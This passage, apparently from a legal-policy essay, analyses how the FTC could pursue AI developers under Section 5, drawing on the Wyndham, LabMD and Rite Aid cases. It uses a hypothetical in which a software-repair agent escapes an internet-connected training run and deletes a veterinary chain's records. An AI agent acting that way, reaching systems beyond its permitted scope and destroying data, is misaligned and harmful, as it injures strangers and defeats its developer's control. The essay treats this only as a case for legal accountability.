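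The statement is also unlikely to displace state safety laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The agency wrote that federal law preempts a state law to the extent that the two conflict, and that a state law requiring companies to deceive customers would conflict. ICLE, which generally favors national AI rules, knows of no state law that makes it impossible to comply with both that law and Section 5. SB 53 does not seem to, since it also forbids deception.

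The order gave the FTC 90 days, and the agency finished almost four months late. By then, Colorado had repealed and replaced the law that the order criticized. When the FTC asked for comments, Ferguson wrote that they would help it produce a policy that advances Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. Congress designed the agency to be more independent of the president than that, with five seats and no more than three commissioners from one party. In March 2025, Trump fired both Democratic commissioners. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and that September the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case. By July 2026, the FTC had no Democratic commissioners, so nobody inside it was likely to dissent in public.

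This matters for safety claims because several frontier developers are accused of breaking safety promises, and the FTC has to choose which to pursue. If the agency sued only one that had quarreled with the administration, as Anthropic did over military uses of its models, the company could argue that the FTC was punishing it for its politics. If the agency spared one with allies in the White House, rivals would conclude that political connections mattered more than keeping safety promises. A well-documented complaint would make either choice harder to defend. Anyone with evidence of a false safety claim still has good reason to send it to several state attorneys general as well as the FTC.

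## Unfairness as a route when no false statement can be shown

A developer can avoid most deception claims by saying nothing about safety, but careless testing may still be an unfair practice under Section 5. The FTC has applied this theory to data security. According to CDT (2017), a technology policy group, the agency's early cases relied on misleading privacy policies and other public promises, but in 2005 it began to argue that unreasonably weak security was unfair whatever the company had told the public.

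### The three-part test

Congress wrote the test into the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that:

1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The wording comes largely from a letter the FTC sent to two senators in 1980, after Congress had briefly refused to fund the agency over its attempt to ban all advertising aimed at children. In the letter, the FTC said it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms". Substantial injury usually means lost money, but it can also mean an unwarranted risk to health or safety, or a small loss to each of many people.

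The FTC normally expects consumers to avoid injury by choosing a different seller. It intervenes when a seller makes that difficult, for example by withholding important information about a product's performance. When it weighs benefits, it also considers the burdens a remedy would place on society, including weaker incentives to innovate. It does not have to show that the seller intended harm.

### *Wyndham* and careless security

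Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text, that it had no firewalls at critical points, and that the username and password for one hotel's system were both "micros".

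In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit refused to dismiss the unfairness claim against Wyndham before trial. Wyndham had argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The court replied that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if somebody else is the more direct cause. This reasoning applies at least as well to a developer whose agent escapes, since the developer built the agent and chose to run it.

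Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The court answered that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels. Wyndham settled later that year, so no court decided whether its security was unfair.

### *LabMD* and the order that was too vague

LabMD was a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone installed a file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer, against company policy, and the program exposed a file with personal information about 9,300 people. A security firm called Tiversa downloaded the file and offered to sell its services to LabMD. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

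The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case against LabMD because the agency had not proved that substantial injury had happened or was likely. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016 and ordered the company to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the order. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was unfair. TeachPrivacy notes that the court seems to have avoided a conflict with *Wyndham* by not deciding whether it was.

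Tjoflat objected that nobody could tell what the order required. In his example, the FTC complains that LabMD has not adopted some safeguard, x. The agency's expert testifies that every reasonable program includes x, LabMD's expert disagrees, and nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them. If the judge orders x anyway, the FTC can ask for y and then z, until the court is in effect running the company. LabMD faced penalties of up to $41,484 per violation or per day, and Tjoflat thought that imposing them under such a vague order might deny it due process.

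He also wrote that a practice that causes injury is unfair only if it violates a standard found in a statute, the Constitution or the common law. In LabMD's case, he identified that standard as negligence. An FTC case over a badly contained AI agent could also rest on negligence.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The FTC has also applied unfairness to an AI system. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in some stores to spot suspected shoplifters. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never tested the technology's accuracy before deploying it and did not ask its first vendor about testing, even though that vendor's contract disclaimed accuracy. In one five-day period, a single photograph in the database set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Employees acting on false alerts told customers to leave or called the police, and in one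 case searched an 11-year-old girl.

The facial recognition charge did not depend on a false statement. Rite Aid had told its customers nothing about the system and had instructed employees not to reveal it. According to the FTC, the settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the images it collected and any algorithms developed from them. No judge ruled on the allegations, and Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023) reports that Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with them.

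The Rite Aid case is probably the closest precedent for AI safety, because the FTC treated a failure to test and monitor an AI system as unlawful in itself. But Rite Aid deliberately used its system on the public, whereas a developer whose agent escapes from a training run never intended it to reach anybody.

### An agent that damages a stranger's server

Suppose a start-up trains an agent to repair faulty software and has published nothing about containment. An engineer connects the training machines to the internet to save time. The agent reaches a server belonging to a chain of veterinary clinics and deletes the clinics' records. The clinics spend $300,000 restoring them, and 20,000 pet owners lose their appointments.

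The injury has already happened and much of it is financial, so the FTC could easily show that it was substantial. The start-up would argue that the clinics are not "consumers", because they never bought anything from it.

The FTC has often protected people who were not customers of the company it acted against. In 1973 it acted against Philip Morris for distributing free razor blades in a way that let small children get them. It also took action against MyEx.com, a site that posted people's intimate images without their consent and charged them to take the images down. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court held a website liable for letting fraudsters create checks on other people's bank accounts, although many of the victims had never used the site.

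Most of those victims were individuals, so the pet owners fit the precedents better than the clinics do. The FTC sometimes protects small businesses too, but it would have a harder time calling a company like Hugging Face a consumer, and would probably look for harm to the platform's users.

It should be easy to prove that the pet owners could not reasonably have avoided the harm, since they had never heard of the start-up. The start-up might argue that the clinics should have patched their server, but few vets could keep out an agent trained to find faults in software.

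### Whether a small chance of vast harm is "likely"

The FTC would have a much harder case if the agent had harmed nobody and the agency relied on the chance of a catastrophe. According to HealthBlawg (2016), the commissioners in *LabMD* thought a practice could be unfair if the potential injury was large, even if it was improbable. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that reading when it put the order on hold in 2016. IAPP's *US appeals court narrows FTC's unfair standard in LabMD case* explains that the court did not require a high probability of injury but would not accept a low one. That ruling was temporary, and the 2018 decision did not settle whether a small chance of a large injury is enough.

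The statute's wording supports the court's reading. In its 1980 letter, the FTC said that "a significant risk of concrete harm" could be enough, but Congress chose the word "likely". The FTC could cite *International Harvester*, in which it found the tractor maker's failure to warn unfair even though spraying fuel had injured only about a dozen people across some 1.3 million tractors. But those injuries had already happened, so the FTC did not have to predict them.

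Whether harm is likely also depends on whether the FTC defines the practice as a single training run or a year of them. Suppose each of the start-up's runs has a 1% chance of an escape that damages somebody's computer. A single run is unlikely to cause damage, but over 200 independent runs a year, the chance of at least one damaging escape is about 87%. If each run also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance is only 0.02%, which is hard to call likely. The FTC would therefore do better to build its case on ordinary damage than on catastrophe.

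State law may be more flexible. Connecticut's courts, for example, have continued to use factors the FTC adopted in 1964, which include whether a practice is unethical or offends public policy. A state suing under those factors might not have to show that a catastrophe was likely.

### Weighing the benefits

The Third Circuit described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis that considers the probability and expected size of the harm. The start-up would point to the benefits of its agent, which might one day repair hospital software. The FTC would reply that the practice in question is leaving the training machines connected to the internet, and that the main benefit of doing so is convenience. The FTC's framing seems right, since the start-up could train the same agent on isolated machines. The start-up's savings count only if they benefit consumers or competition, perhaps through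 lower prices.

Suppose isolation would cost $500,000 a year, and customers would eventually pay all of it. At 200 runs a year and a 1% chance of escape per run, the start-up should expect two escapes a year. If each causes $300,000 of damage, the expected harm is $600,000 a year, slightly more than the cost of isolation, so the FTC wins.

The possibility of catastrophe could outweigh the ordinary damage in this calculation. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance per run adds $200 million a year to the expected harm, while a one-in-a-billion chance adds only $200,000. Nobody can measure such probabilities well enough to know which figure is closer, so a judge would have good reason to decide the case on the ordinary damage alone.

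### What a specific enough order would say

After *LabMD*, the FTC could not safely order the start-up to maintain "a containment program reasonably designed to prevent harm". Tjoflat suggested that a narrower order might have survived, such as one requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorized programs. An order against the start-up could forbid it to train any agent that can run code on a machine with a route to the internet. It could also require the start-up to stop a run within ten minutes of an alert about an outside connection, and to keep its logs for a year. A judge could check compliance from the logs without hearing from rival experts.

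Specific orders go out of date, though. The next agent might escape through a contractor's laptop, which the order does not cover. The order would also block harmless training that requires an agent to search the web, unless the FTC listed sites the agent could visit.

Most of the FTC's existing data-security orders contained language like LabMD's, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). Companies had agreed to those orders in settlements, and Rite Aid similarly agreed to stop using biometric surveillance if it could not control the risks, a term Tjoflat might have rejected. His decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can challenge an FTC administrative order in any circuit where it does business. An AI developer with customers in Florida could therefore take its case to the Eleventh Circuit.

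### What each theory must prove

| | Deception | Unfairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading claim, omission or practice | Required | Not required |
| Effect on consumers | Likely to affect a choice or conduct | Substantial injury, actual or likely |
| Whether consumers could avoid it | Not a separate element | The FTC must show they could not |
| Benefits of the practice | Not weighed | Must not outweigh the injury |
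| Most natural order | Stop making the claim | Change the conduct |

Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness. The Third Circuit quotes the Commission's description of deception as a "particularly well-established and streamlined subset" of unfairness. If the start-up had advertised that its training machines had no internet access, the FTC could challenge the claim without calculating how much it would cost to isolate them. But an order against the claim might leave the machines connected, whereas an unfairness order could require the start-up to disconnect them.

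A safety framework can help the FTC prove unfairness even if nobody outside the company has read it. Rite Aid allegedly ignored its own rules requiring evenly lit photographs of people without glasses, and the FTC cited those rules as evidence that the company knew bad photographs caused false alerts. A developer's framework that calls for isolating dangerous training runs likewise shows that the developer knew about the danger and considered isolation practical. A hedge such as "we aim to isolate" might defeat a deception claim, but it would do little to weaken this evidence.

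Published statements can also affect whether consumers could have protected themselves. The Third Circuit thought it plausible that Wyndham's customers could not avoid the risk partly because the company's privacy policy had overstated its security.

The start-up has no framework, but the FTC could cite its competitors' frameworks. The start-up might answer that OpenAI can afford precautions that a company with 12 employees cannot. That would be a reasonable answer for not building an elaborate monitoring system, but a poor one for not unplugging a cable.

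### The objection that this is regulation through litigation

Wyndham complained that the FTC had never told companies which security practices it required. *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), a law firm's alert, described the ruling as allowing "post-hoc enforcement actions against the victims of cyberattacks". The complaint is stronger for AI, because engineers have had much less time to agree on how to contain an AI agent than on where to put a firewall.

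The reply is that Congress chose this method after it considered listing unfair practices in 1914 and concluded that businesses could always invent more. The Third Circuit held that Wyndham was entitled only to notice that a court could find its conduct unfair, and it had little sympathy for a company that hackers had breached three times. The FTC had alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points, rather than weak ones.

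By the same reasoning, the start-up could hardly claim surprise if an earlier agent had escaped over the same connection. It would have a much better defense if it had isolated its machines properly and the agent had found a flaw that no engineer knew about.

A developer could also argue that the FTC lacks the expertise to judge AI containment. The agency once declined to require fuller disclosure about aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more suitable expertise or authority were already studying their safety. That is a good reason for caution about a case built on catastrophic risk, but the FTC can decide whether a company should have kept its agent away from a vet's server without resolving the debate over catastrophic risk.
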